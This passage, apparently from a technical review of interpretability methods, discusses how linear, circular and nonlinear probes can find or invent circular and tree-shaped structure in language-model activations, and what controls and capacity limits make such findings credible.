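The day of the month doesn't help a linear probe if the activations encode it separately from the month. The twelve targets for the 15th, for example, are spread evenly round the circle, so they average to the centre. If a network only adds a vector for "March" to a vector for "15", the probe's R² can't exceed about 0.977. Pythia's probe passed that level by step 512, so by then the activations combined the month and the day in a form that a linear probe could read. The final R² of 0.998 corresponds to a typical error of two or three days. But this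 score isn't evidence that the activations represent the months in order, because the probe saw every month in training.

Training the probe on eleven months and testing it on the twelfth, in both the untrained and the trained network, would settle the question. This would be a much better comparison than the two scores of 0.956 and 0.998. If the twelve months are equidistant, holding out whole months lowers R² from 0.977 to about −0.19, the no-structure level given earlier.

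The rise in circularness is better evidence that training produced some order, but it isn't conclusive. Days in the same month resemble each other even when the months are unordered. This makes nearby days more similar on average than distant ones and adds some power to the yearly wave.

Fadnavis and colleagues also looked for the ring in Gemma 2 2B with persistent homology, a method that detects holes in a cloud of points. The signal in the full activations was no stronger than in phase-scrambled data (p = 1.0), but after projection onto the probe's two dimensions it was 36 times the scrambled average. They took this to confirm that the dates form a circle within a small part of the activation space. However, a circular probe fitted to unordered months would also output a ring, so a fair comparison has to refit the probe to permuted months before looking for the hole.

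### Why random features are enough

The month calculation depends on the probe having seen every month. Kutluozen and colleagues describe a more general way for a random network to pass, which works on values the probe has never seen.

Each unit in a random network responds to a smoothly varying input, such as the angle of the clock hand, with some arbitrary smooth curve. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these curves. The more distinct curves it has, the more shapes it can make, and with several hundred, some weighted sum comes close to almost any smooth function of the angle, much as a Fourier series builds a function out of waves. Cosine and sine are among the easiest targets because they are about as smooth as functions of an angle can be. The formal result covers random networks whose units can together represent the variable. For any chosen error, a wide enough network of this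 kind almost certainly allows a linear readout at least that accurate.

The theorem doesn't specify how wide the network must be. In the simulation mentioned earlier, about 100 units were enough for a linear probe to recover pairs of hidden coordinates from a random network, and language models have thousands.

### Turning the regression round

Their remedy is to predict the activations from the labels as well, and to score this fit by reverse R², the measure used earlier for the number helix. For a circular label t = (cos θ, sin θ) and activations x with mean x̄, it is

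reverse R² = 1 − (average of ‖x − Wt − c‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where least squares chooses the matrix W and the constant c. As with the helix, extra activation dimensions give this fit no extra freedom.

In the simulation, reverse R² levelled off near 0.2 for the random network. When the researchers trained a network of 1,024 units to output the coordinates, reverse R² reached 0.994 with a penalty on large weights and 0.784 without one. Forward R² was 1.000 in both cases. They argue that reading a variable from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so the penalty pushes the variable into the directions where the activations vary most.

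For weekdays, reverse R² can be calculated from the mean activation for each day, so that differences between sentences don't lower it. If the seven means lie on a flat circle in calendar order, the labels predict them completely, and reverse R² is 1. If every pair of means is the same distance apart, their variance is spread equally over six dimensions. The two label coordinates account for two of these, so reverse R² is 2/6, or 1/3. Forward R² is 1 in both cases.

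Between these extremes lies the earlier mixture of a true circle of radius a and a unique part of length b for each day. With ρ = a²/b² as before,

reverse R² = (7ρ + 2) / (7ρ + 6)

The held-out day's angle becomes correct once ρ exceeds 1/14. Reverse R² at that point is 0.38, barely above its value with no circle. Testing on a held-out day is therefore a more sensitive way to detect a circle, while reverse R² better measures how much of the difference between the days the circle explains.

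| Mean activations for the seven days | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Flat circle | 1 | 1 |
| Closed curve with radii 4, 2 and 1 for one, two and three turns a week | 1 | 0.76 |
| Circle and unique parts of equal length | 1 | 0.69 |
| Seven equidistant points | 1 | 0.33 |

Kutluozen and colleagues caution that all their measures are linear, so a network that encodes a variable faithfully along a curved path also gets a low score. In the second row, for example, 24 per cent of the closed curve's variance lowers its score, even though neighbouring days are closest together and the curve follows the calendar all the way round. A high reverse R² is good evidence for a flat circle, but a middling value could come from a more complicated curve, from features unique to each day, or from both.

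To compare networks with different spectra, Kutluozen and colleagues also divide reverse R² by its highest possible value, which is the share of variance in as many leading principal components as there are independent label coordinates. For weekdays, the undivided value is safer because the ratio can be badly misleading. If the seven points are equidistant, reverse R² and its highest possible value are both 2/6, so the ratio is 1 for the calendar order and for the other 359 circular orders.

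Their second measure, spectral concentration, tests whether the leading directions of the activations are the ones that follow the labels. For a circle, it takes the top two principal components, rescales them to equal variance and computes reverse R² on them. The flat circle scores 1, and so does the closed curve in the table, because its largest part is the weekly circle. For seven equidistant points, the top two components are arbitrary and the score averages 1/3. Spectral concentration therefore gives high scores to some curved codes that get lower scores on reverse R², as long as the basic circle is their largest component.

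The third measure is transfer, or how well a probe trained under one condition works under another. Kutluozen and colleagues drew the same scenes in two visual styles and checked whether a probe trained on one style worked on the other. In the simulation, a related test outside the training conditions separated trained from random networks only at small and moderate widths, because very wide random networks did as well as trained ones. For weekdays, a probe could be trained on English names and tested on Spanish ones. Passing this test would show that "Monday" and "lunes" have similar activations. A lookup table would also pass, so the test would provide little evidence about the order of the days.

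In six pretrained vision models, the three measures showed more structure than a random network would give but much less than the high probe scores suggest. Kutluozen and colleagues treat a high score on the measures as necessary for a mostly linear code, but not as proof of one.

### Spikes that come from counting

Training can also produce a periodic pattern that means very little. To look for circles of digits, researchers often take a network's embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 (the vectors it assigns to tokens before any processing), treat them as a signal along the number line, and compute its Fourier spectrum. A spike at period 10 means that the average embedding differs between last digits.

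*Convergent Evolution* found such spikes in every language model it examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and in older word embeddings. They also appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, with no network involved. Writers prefer round numbers, so the counts rise and fall with a period of 10.

The study then trained networks of up to about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens and used linear probes to read each number's last digit. It scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance and 100 for perfect accuracy. Probes on a Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, scored 85. Probes on an LSTM, an older recurrent architecture, stayed at chance even though the LSTM had a larger spike at period 10.

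A theorem in the paper explains how this is possible. The power at period 10 and its harmonics is proportional to how far apart the averages for the ten digits are. But a probe has to sort individual numbers, so its success also depends on how widely the numbers with the same last digit scatter. The theorem states that no linear probe can beat chance without any such power, but that however large the power is, for some embeddings no linear probe can read the digit appreciably better than chance.

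The proof of the second half places all the numbers on a line, at A × (last digit) + B × (the number without its last digit). If B is large, the last digits along the line repeatedly run from 0 to 9. A linear classifier that predicts the last digit can cut the line into at most ten intervals, and any long interval contains every digit about equally often. With 1,000 numbers, its accuracy can't exceed 10.9 per cent, but the power at period 10 depends only on A and can be arbitrarily large.

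The first half of the statement is slightly too strong. If one class has the values −3, 1, 1 and 1, and another has the value 0 four times, both average 0, yet a cut at 0.5 sorts seven of the eight correctly. The statement does hold for a logistic-regression probe at its best fit, which the study used, because such a probe gives no weight to a direction in which the classes have equal averages.

In the LSTM, the embeddings differed between digits, but other factors caused even more variation in the same directions. Adding residual connections, which let information skip layers, reduced this imbalance and raised κ for the last digit from chance to 39.

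Keeping the architecture but changing what the network could learn from the text gives a finer baseline than random weights. The study did this with the Transformer, and the spikes remained after every change.

| What the network could learn from | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| The original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in view at a time | 77.2 |
| One number in view at a time | 45.0 |
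| Windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped in from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn at random, with the same overall frequencies | Chance |

The last row is the most useful for interpreting spikes. That network was trained on billions of tokens, and its number embeddings had the period-10 spike, but the only information in the text about any number was how common it was. An untrained network would not have revealed that number frequencies alone can produce the spike, because the spike comes from training.

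The accuracy of circular probes differed just as sharply between two Transformers trained only on addition. On the last digit, it was 84 per cent for one and 11 per cent for the other. The first had learned to add numbers of up to nine digits, which its tokenizer splits into chunks of three. Each chunk of an answer is a sum that wraps round to 0 at 1,000, so the task is cyclic. The second worked with sums below 1,000, in which every number is a single token and nothing wraps round.

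The 11 per cent result shows that a circular probe can't extract last digits from just any embeddings. The 84 per cent result shows that the first network's embeddings separate the digits well, but it doesn't establish the paper's claim that they are clock-like. As with Levy and Geva's digit probes, embeddings that separate the ten digits without ordering them could give the same result. The paper lacks a control that runs the same probe with the digits permuted.

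### Circles from word counts

Spikes in number frequencies come from how often each token occurs. How often words occur near each other is a richer statistic that can produce a genuine circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the circle of months from this statistic in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*.

They start with word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from these co-occurrences alone. For each pair of words i and j, let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding them close together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate frequencies. The models in effect compress a table with the entries

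Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½ (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

An entry is positive if the pair occurs together more often than chance. Suppose the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so that March and April have the same entry as October and November. Each row of the 12 × 12 table is then the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are cosine and sine waves round the year, and an embedding model uses the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as its principal components. If nearby months co-occur more than distant ones, the pair with the largest eigenvalues is normally the cosine and sine that complete one cycle per year. These two put the months on a circle in calendar order, and the faster waves add ripples.

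The derivation uses no labels or probes. Karkada and colleagues found that its predictions closely match word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of a large language model. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and derives, for example, the circle of fifths in embeddings of musical chords.

The theory also gives a concrete case of the curved-code caveat. In real text, the table's entries for months fall off roughly exponentially with distance. Given the eigenvalues for that pattern (which the paper does not calculate), the basic circle can account for at most 63 per cent of the variance between the twelve months, and the ripples account for the rest. A reverse R² of 0.6 for months is therefore about as high as one should expect from a circle with this origin, and should not be read as a partial failure.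 For comparison, twelve unordered months would have a reverse R² of 2/11, or 0.18.

The circle can form even when months don't appear near each other. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months and retrained the embeddings, and the circle survived at moderate embedding sizes. They explain this by a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects many other words. If "snow" occurs near January and February, and "beach" near July and August, such words are enough to place the months on the circle.

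### Is an inherited circle an artefact?

PCA shows the circle without using labels, so the circle isn't an artefact of the probe. A probe should also be able to place a month that was left out of its training data. Karkada and colleagues explain why a network's activations for the months form a circle, so their work doesn't count against a researcher who claims only that the circle exists.

The result weakens the common inference that a circle shows the network has learned how the calendar works, because word2vec also has the circle and can't answer questions about dates. If the circle depends on words about weather, a probe for months may be reading the seasonal climate of the places that most of the training text describes. Weather doesn't follow the days of the week, so a weekday circle would need another source, such as the habits of the working week.

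For weekdays or months, an untrained baseline that keeps the trained word embeddings, like Hewitt and Liang's, could inherit a circle from them. Resetting all the network's weights rules this out. The two baselines test different things, so a paper should report which one it used.

A useful third comparison is to fit the same probe to word2vec vectors trained on similar text and measure how much the language model improves on them. It may not improve on them at all for month names alone. Full dates leave room for improvement, because a linear probe reaches an R² of about 0.977 when each date is represented by adding the word vectors for its month and day, such as "March" and "15", compared with 0.998 for the trained Pythia. The language model could also do better on a phrase such as "very early on Monday", since word2vec has only one vector for "Monday" and can't move it towards Sunday.

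## What extra freedom do nonlinear probes have, and when is it justified?

A nonlinear probe can read positions on curves that no linear map could straighten, but it can also produce a shape that the activations don't have. The risk depends on whether training can adjust the nonlinear part. A fixed step that follows from the claim, such as turning two coordinates into an angle, needs little justification. A trained network needs tests on held-out types even when its input has only one or two dimensions, because it can still arrange seven clusters in any order.

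### Fixed steps, fixed features and trained networks

The circular probe is slightly nonlinear because it applies atan2 after its linear map. Moving the output to the nearest point on a given curve is a similar step. Neither step has parameters (numbers that training adjusts), so the probe's freedom comes from the linear map, which has 2D + 2 parameters for D dimensions and a constant term. Training on the angle alone loosens the task a little, because each day only has to lie in the right direction from the centre, at any distance. For seven days, three dimensions are enough to put every day on the correct line through the centre, though some days may be on the wrong side.

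A fixed feature expansion computes many nonlinear functions of the activation, chosen in advance or at random, and trains only a linear readout of them. With 512 features, for example, seven points in a plane become seven points in 512 dimensions, where they are usually affinely independent, so the readout can map each one to any target. Kernel regression has a similar effect without computing the features explicitly.

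A trained network also learns its own features. The table compares probes that output a cosine and a sine. Its last column assumes that each day's activations are nearly identical.

| Probe | Parameters for 2 dimensions | Parameters for 4,096 dimensions | Dimensions needed to fit all 360 weekday circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map, then atan2 | 6 | 8,194 | 6 |
| 512 fixed random features, then a linear map | 1,026 | 1,026 | 1 |
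| Network with one hidden layer of 32 units | 162 | 131,170 | 1 |
| Network with two hidden layers of 128 units | 17,154 | 541,186 | 1 |

A probe's parameter count is a poor guide to its capacity. On 4,096 dimensions, the random-feature probe has fewer parameters than the linear probe, but it can fit all 360 circles from a single dimension.

Six hidden units are enough for a network to do the same. Choose any direction along which the seven mean activations have different values, and call these values u₁ to u₇ in increasing order. A common type of hidden unit outputs zero up to some threshold and then rises in a straight line. Six of them give

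output = t₁ + c₁ max(0, u − u₁) + … + c₆ max(0, u − u₆)

where t₁ is the target for the first day on the line. As u increases, the output traces a path that can turn at each day it reaches. Choose c₁ so that the path arrives at the second target when u = u₂, then c₂ so that it arrives at the third, and so on. The path passes through all seven targets, whatever their order. Twelve units can also hold the output still across the width of each cluster, so new sentences about the same days land in the right places too.

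A linear probe on one dimension has an average R² of 0.17 over the same orders. So reducing activations to a few principal components, as Engels and colleagues did, limits a linear probe but barely limits a network.

Held-out types still help, but they test less than they do for a linear probe. Suppose the days lie in calendar order along a straight line, and the nonlinear probe bends that line into a ring. If Wednesday is missing from training, it will probably still land between Tuesday and Thursday, at about the right angle, so the test confirms the order of the days but not that the network represents them as a ring. Holding out Monday or Sunday is more informative, because they are neighbours on a ring but opposite ends of a line. Researchers should report the held-out error for each day separately, since an average could hide large errors at those two ends.

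### The case for the best possible probe

Pimentel and colleagues prefer the most accurate probe because it gives the tightest estimate of the information that an activation R carries about a label T. The reason is that any probe that outputs probabilities gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − average log loss of the probe

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation. The log loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the probe gives the correct label. This average is over the whole distribution and is estimated on new data. For seven equally likely days, H(T) is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. If a probe has a loss of 0.8 bits, the activation carries at least 2.01 bits about the day. A better probe with a loss of 0.3 bits raises this lower bound to 2.51 bits.

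The argument also counters the worry that the probe has learned the task by itself. Processing can't create information about the label, so whatever a probe extracts must already have been in the activation. Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (White, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) adds that restricting probes to linear maps seems arbitrary, because a network need not store its knowledge linearly. This is a fair point about curves, since many can't be read linearly.

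But the same reasoning shows that information is a weak test of what a network has done. If no two sentences have the same activations, the activations carry exactly as much information about the label as the sentences do.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that depends on who is reading. First choose a family V of permitted readers, such as all linear maps. Then

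usable information = lowest loss in V without the activation − lowest loss in V with it

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a restricted family, computation can create usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of encryption, which makes a text's information unusable to a reader who can't decode it. Decrypting the text makes the information usable again. Xu and colleagues show that R² is another special case, so an ordinary linear probe's score already measures usable information for linear readers.

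### A spiral and a hairpin

A spiral shows how the two measures differ. Suppose the activation for a position t between 0 and 1 is the point (t cos(6πt), t sin(6πt)), which circles the centre three times while moving steadily outwards. Every position has its own point, so t can be recovered exactly from the activation. A linear probe gets an R² of only 0.05, because each turn cancels most of the trend from the one before.

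Adding one fixed feature, the squared distance from the centre, which equals t², raises R² to at least 0.94. If a later layer of the network computed that distance, it would add no information about t in the first sense, but it would make most of t usable by linear readers. Researchers should use the expressive probe to test whether the position survives in the activations, and the restricted probe to test whether positions are laid out so that a simple later step could use them.

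A different problem arises when a curve folds back on itself, as in a hairpin with the first half of the positions on one straight arm and the second half on a parallel arm that runs back beside it. A linear probe can tell which arm a point is on, which gives an R² of 0.75. It can't also use the distance along the arm, because position increases with that distance on one arm and decreases with it on the other. A nonlinear probe can combine arm and distance to reach an R² of 1. If the gap between the arms closes, R² falls to 0 for every probe, whatever its capacity, because each point then has two equally likely positions whose average is always the midpoint.

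Usable information is no better than mutual information at detecting an invented circle. A linear probe can extract all 2.81 bits about the day from seven affinely independent means, whatever their order, so the circle still needs a test on held-out days. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the related point that the geometry in such a measure comes from the transformations that the probe family allows.

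### Four probes for one digit

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) compared four readouts on the same activations. They gave Gemma 2 2B sums such as 327 + 471 and trained probes at the equals sign to predict the first digit of the model's answer. Their 800 examples were balanced between right and wrong answers and split 70 to 30 between training and testing.

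The linear probe outputs one number and rounds it. The circular probe computes an angle with atan2 and divides the full turn into ten parts. Logistic regression has a separate set of weights for each digit, and the network has a hidden layer of 512 units. The table gives approximate accuracies for the first two settings. For the third, free-form reasoning, Sun and colleagues trained the probes on plain sums of numbers with up to five digits and report the accuracy at the best layer. The parameter counts follow from the model's width of 2,304.

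| Probe | Parameters | Plain sums (%) | Structured reasoning steps (%) | Free-form reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2,305 | Low | Low | 3 |
| Circular | 4,608 | 92 | 85 | 66 |
| Logistic regression | 23,040 | 92 | 92 | 87 |
| Network | 1,185,290 | 92 | 92 | 85 |

Sun and colleagues take the circular probe's success on plain sums with so few parameters as support for a circular code. But they ran no arbitrary-label control, such as retraining the probe on permuted digits. Logistic regression, which assumes no order among the digits, did equally well, so the digits are linearly separable. A circular probe with 2,304 dimensions might therefore be able to arrange them in many orders.

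The test also doesn't cover the full circle. Two three-digit numbers add up to at least 200, so the first digit runs from 2 to 9. These digits span 252° and leave a gap between 9 and 2, so an open arc would do as well as a ring.

A circular arrangement of the digits doesn't explain the linear probe's failure. On a perfect circle with the digits 2 to 9 in their places, the best linear readout has an R² of 0.89 and rounds to the right digit for half of them (3, 5, 6 and 8). Noise would lower both figures, but a probe that recovers nothing useful probably has another problem, such as its penalty on large weights. On free-form text, the linear probe scored 3 per cent, while always answering with the most common digit would score at least 10 per cent.

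Plots of the leading principal components, which Sun and colleagues made without using the labels, are better evidence for the circle. The first digits of the correct answers formed a roughly circular layout at layer 25 but not at layer 15. On free-form text, the circular probe scored about 20 points lower than logistic regression, which suggests that this layout is only part of how the model encodes the digits.

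The researchers did test whether an expressive probe might be reading the two numbers and adding them itself. Probes trained on the correct answer instead of the model's exceeded 90 per cent accuracy, even though half the model's answers were wrong. At layer 5, network probes could already read the digits of both numbers with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy, but the correct answer became readable only much later. This is good evidence that the probes needed computation the model had done between those layers, though it isn't evidence about the order of the digits.

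### Reading a pendulum's angle

A probe has less room to memorise a short list when its target is a continuous angle. In *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional experimental data*, Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) trained a network on videos of a swinging pendulum without giving it the pendulum's angle. The network learned to compress each pair of frames into a few numbers that could be used to predict the numbers for the next pair. Probes then read the cosine and sine of the angle from the compressed numbers, and atan2 converted these to an angle.

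The table shows their errors on 200 videos kept out of training for networks that compressed to two or eight numbers. Each network was trained ten times from different starting weights.

| Probe | Best run, 2 numbers | Average, 2 numbers | Best run, 8 numbers | Average, 8 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 random features | 2.05° | 15.94° | 0.23° | 0.53° |
| 512 random features | 1.62° | 15.79° | 0.17° | 0.20° |
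| Network, 32 units | 1.81° | 15.85° | 0.73° | 1.58° |
| Network, two layers of 128 | 0.28° | 13.49° | 0.20° | 0.23° |
| Network, three layers of 1,024 | 0.23° | 13.44° | 0.17° | 0.21° |

In the best run with two numbers, replacing the probe's 512 random features with a small network cut the error almost sixfold. Martini and colleagues conclude that the two numbers encode the angle along slightly curved coordinates, which the network probe can straighten. The advantage disappears with eight numbers. A researcher who tried only one kind of probe could mistake a difference in how the two probed networks encode the angle for a difference in what they had learned.

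When the code had two numbers, some training runs produced poor codes, and extra probe capacity could not make up for what those codes had lost. On average, a probe with 2.1 million parameters did hardly better than one with 17,154.

Martini and colleagues ran no arbitrary-label control either. The test videos were new, but training covered the same range of angles. A suitable control would cut the circle into 10° sectors, shuffle them and train the same probes on the shuffled angles. The larger networks might learn much of the scrambled map from two smooth coordinates. If they did, their low error on the real angles would be weak evidence of a ring.

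A plot of the two numbers is stronger evidence for the ring. When the points are coloured by the true angle, the colour changes smoothly around a central hole. The whole code is two-dimensional, so the plot needs no projection, and no probe could have created the pattern. The distance from the centre follows the pendulum's speed, and atan2 is a natural choice here because it ignores that distance. However, the study doesn't include a plain linear map followed by atan2. Its "linear probe" uses random features, so the results don't show how much of the angle a truly linear probe could read.

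### Trees as a precedent

Researchers who study grammar have dealt with similar problems for longer, because a sentence's grammatical tree is also a shape that a probe can claim to find. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a matrix B that turns tree steps into squared distances. For the activations hᵢ and hⱼ of two words,

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of steps between the words in the tree

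Linking the words by the shortest set of connections that joins them all then gives a predicted tree.

Squaring the distance is a fixed nonlinearity that determines which shapes can fit. For example, a verb with three dependents is one step from each of them, and the dependents are two steps from each other. With ordinary distances, the verb would have to lie halfway between every two dependents, which is impossible for three. With squared distances, the dependents can lie at the ends of three perpendicular arrows of length 1 from the verb, because the squared distance between any two ends is then 2 by Pythagoras's theorem. Any tree fits exactly if each link has its own perpendicular direction. According to *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a post about the paper, the squared version also worked considerably better in practice.

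As controls, Hewitt and Manning changed the activations but kept the real trees. They trained the same probe on ELMo's word vectors before any context was added, and on two simple mixtures of those vectors that could not have learned grammar. The probe found trees in ELMo and BERT but not in these baselines. It is therefore unlikely that the probe built trees from word identity alone, but these controls don't measure how well it would fit arbitrary trees.

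White and colleagues then replaced the distance with one based on a radial-basis-function (RBF) kernel. If D is the length of B(hᵢ − hⱼ), the new distance is

√(2 − 2 exp(−D² / 2σ²))

where σ sets the scale. The matrix B is the same size as before, so the number of parameters doesn't change. The table compares the two probes on BERT, by the share of tree links they recovered and by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances.

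| Language | Links, linear (%) | Links, RBF (%) | Correlation, linear | Correlation, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The RBF distance always increases with D, so for any given B it ranks the pairs of words exactly as the linear probe does. Both scores in the table depend only on that ranking, so a linear probe with the same B would have recovered the same trees. The improvement must come from how training chose B, and the formula doesn't support White and colleagues' conclusion that BERT encodes part of its grammar nonlinearly. The RBF distance can't exceed √2, so training can't match the true distance between words two or more steps apart and can only push those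 words apart. The fit therefore concentrates on directly linked words, which the first score measures. White and colleagues mention this effect as a partial explanation.

Their other explanation is that the kernel resembles BERT's attention, the mechanism the network uses to compare words. The resemblance is loose, because attention applies a different matrix to each of the two words. But it suggests that, in general, a good reason to choose a particular fixed nonlinearity is that a later part of the network applies the same one.

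The study does not report selectivity, on the grounds that control tasks label word types, whereas syntax trees describe whole sentences. Hewitt and Liang had already worked around this for grammatical links by giving each word type a rule for which word it links to. For distances, a researcher could assign each word type a random point in space and train the probe on the distances between those points.

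### Relation types as directions

The polar probe uses direction as well as distance. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, trained one matrix so that the arrows between linked words point the same way if their grammatical relations match and are at right angles if they differ. They measured how well the angle between two arrows reveals whether the relations match, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The polar probe scored 95, the structural probe 74 and the raw activations 80. A polar probe trained on a network with random weights scored 50.

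The raw score of 80 shows how much the probe could get from word classes. Nouns cluster together, as do verbs, so arrows from verbs to their subjects are already roughly parallel. The random network's score of 50 is surprisingly low, since recognising "the" should be enough to identify many relations between articles and nouns. The score may be low partly because the probe was hard to train on random activations. The study had no control with arbitrary relations.

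*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) later found a shortcut that none of these baselines had revealed. On purpose-built sentences, structural and polar probes both tended to link words that were close together. Using adverbs to move a subject three words away from its verb lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A similar test for a circular probe would be to switch the city from Oslo to Sydney in prompts about dates.

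Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, designed their data to guard against both problems. Their prompts describe random arrangements, such as which objects lie left of or above which others on a grid. The probe reads the objects from a list in fixed order at the end, so the distance between words no longer reveals which objects are linked. The linear map from 4,096 dimensions to 512 has about 2.1 million parameters, as many as the largest network in the pendulum study, but it can't succeed by memorising one position for each object, because an object such as "ball" has a different place in each arrangement.

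In Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation with the true structure peaked at about 0.80 for identifying which items were linked and between 0.50 and 0.70 for identifying the type of link. With random weights, it was near 0. The probe achieved most of its performance with about 32 output dimensions. New wordings for the relations reduced the scores modestly. New names reduced them much more, so the probe had learned something specific to the 13 names it trained on, but the scores still stayed well above the baseline.

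The same design would work for a circle. A prompt could describe guests around a table, with one at the head and each of the others placed relative to a neighbour. If the order changes from prompt to prompt, a guest's name alone doesn't predict the angle, so a circular probe has to read each guest's place from the context.

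## How can a probe's capacity be limited?

Researchers can limit a probe by giving it fewer input dimensions, fewer hidden units, smaller weights or less training data. Several of these limits worked well in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, where the probe had to memorise labels for a whole vocabulary. But most of the four barely restrict a probe that only has to place the seven days of the week on a circle. For a circular probe, the most effective limit is usually the number of input dimensions.

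### Limits that worked for words

Hewitt and Liang varied each limit separately on the first layer of ELMo. They then used selectivity to pick one setting by hand for each probe. The table gives selectivity, with accuracy on the real task in brackets.

| Task and probe | No limit | Dropout of 0.4 | Hand-picked limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 26.0 (97.2) | 29.8 (97.1) | 33.0 (97.0), rank 10 |
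| Tagging, one hidden layer | 4.5 (97.3) | 4.1 (97.5) | 16.6 (97.2), 10 hidden units |
| Tagging, two hidden layers | 4.2 (97.3) | 3.4 (97.4) | 15.4 (97.2), 10 hidden units |
| Dependencies, bilinear | 6.6 (89.0) | 16.7 (90.4) | 7.9 (91.0), weight decay 0.01 |
| Dependencies, one hidden layer | −0.7 (92.3) | 0.7 (93.8) | 6.2 (90.5), weight decay 0.1 |
| Dependencies, two hidden layers | 1.9 (93.9) | 1.3 (94.7) | 3.0 (92.8), 50 hidden units |

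Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the one-layer tagging probe's accuracy by a tenth of a point and almost quadrupled its selectivity. (The results caption gives the smaller size as 10 units, but a passage in the text gives 45.) Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also raised selectivity at some settings. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences raised the tagging probes' selectivity too, but it made the dependency probes much less accurate.

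Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, was the most popular limit at the time. It helped the linear and bilinear probes but did little for the perceptrons. Early stopping had little effect on tagging but made the dependency perceptrons more selective. Even with the best limits, no perceptron was as selective as the linear or bilinear probe for the same task.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, also found that linear probes were more selective on average than perceptrons with 64 hidden units, across 25 language models, most of them much newer than ELMo. Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for grammatical endings such as the plural, but close to zero for a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"). Li and Subramani attribute the near-zero result to surface correlations. A simpler explanation is that a word's spelling nearly always determines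 its dictionary form, so a lookup table can solve both the real task and the control. A lookup table can also solve both tasks for a weekday probe trained on all seven days.

### Why a week needs tighter limits

A limit on a probe's capacity has to be strict relative to the number of types. A probe with ten hidden units can't memorise thousands of words, but it can put any eleven types in any order around a circle, by the construction in the previous section. Reducing the number of training sentences doesn't help either if each day's activations form a tight cluster, because one sentence per day is then enough to fit any of the 360 orders.

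Limiting the rank of the weight matrix has no effect on a circular probe, because the probe has only two outputs and so its rank is never more than 2. Even at that rank, it can fit every ordering of the days of the week from six input dimensions. A rank limit of 10 did restrict Hewitt and Liang's linear probe, which had 45 outputs.

For the same reason, a probe with few outputs can still be flexible. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* uses three output dimensions, the fewest that can hold all the shapes it compares. This restricts the shapes, since three dimensions have room for only four equidistant clusters, but not the order of the labels, because the linear map still reads the full activation.

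### Counting dimensions

If a probe reads m principal components and has a constant term, each output has m + 1 parameters to fit k values, one for each type. The probe can fit every order of the types exactly only if m is at least k − 1. With two components, it has six parameters for the 14 coordinates of the seven days, so it fits most orders badly. Averaged over all orders, R² on the type means is m/(k − 1), provided the means vary in all m dimensions.

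| Components | Parameters | Average R² over all orders, 7 days | Average R² over all orders, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 14 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Engels and colleagues kept five components for both days and months. With a constant term, the probe has 12 parameters. Days have 14 coordinates to fit, which leaves only two to test the circle, while months have 24, which leaves 12. Even a perfect calendar circle can beat the average order by only 0.17 in R² for days, compared with 0.55 for months, so the same five components make a much stricter test for months. The probe that Engels and colleagues fitted inside the sparse autoencoder's plane had only two inputs, so a good fit there would be much better evidence for the order of the days.

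Cutting components can also remove the signal. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets and probed for the depth of nesting. A probe on all 64 dimensions had an R² of 0.44, while a probe on the ten leading components had an R² of 0.08. Most of the readable information about depth was therefore in directions with little variance.

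A few very large activations can make this worse. Li and Subramani found that very few components account for 95 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, because some dimensions take unusually large values. A researcher who keeps only the leading components at such a layer may capture little besides those outliers.

### A penalty on large weights

Ridge regression keeps all the dimensions but makes some of them expensive to use. For a circular probe P with targets t and penalty λ, it minimises

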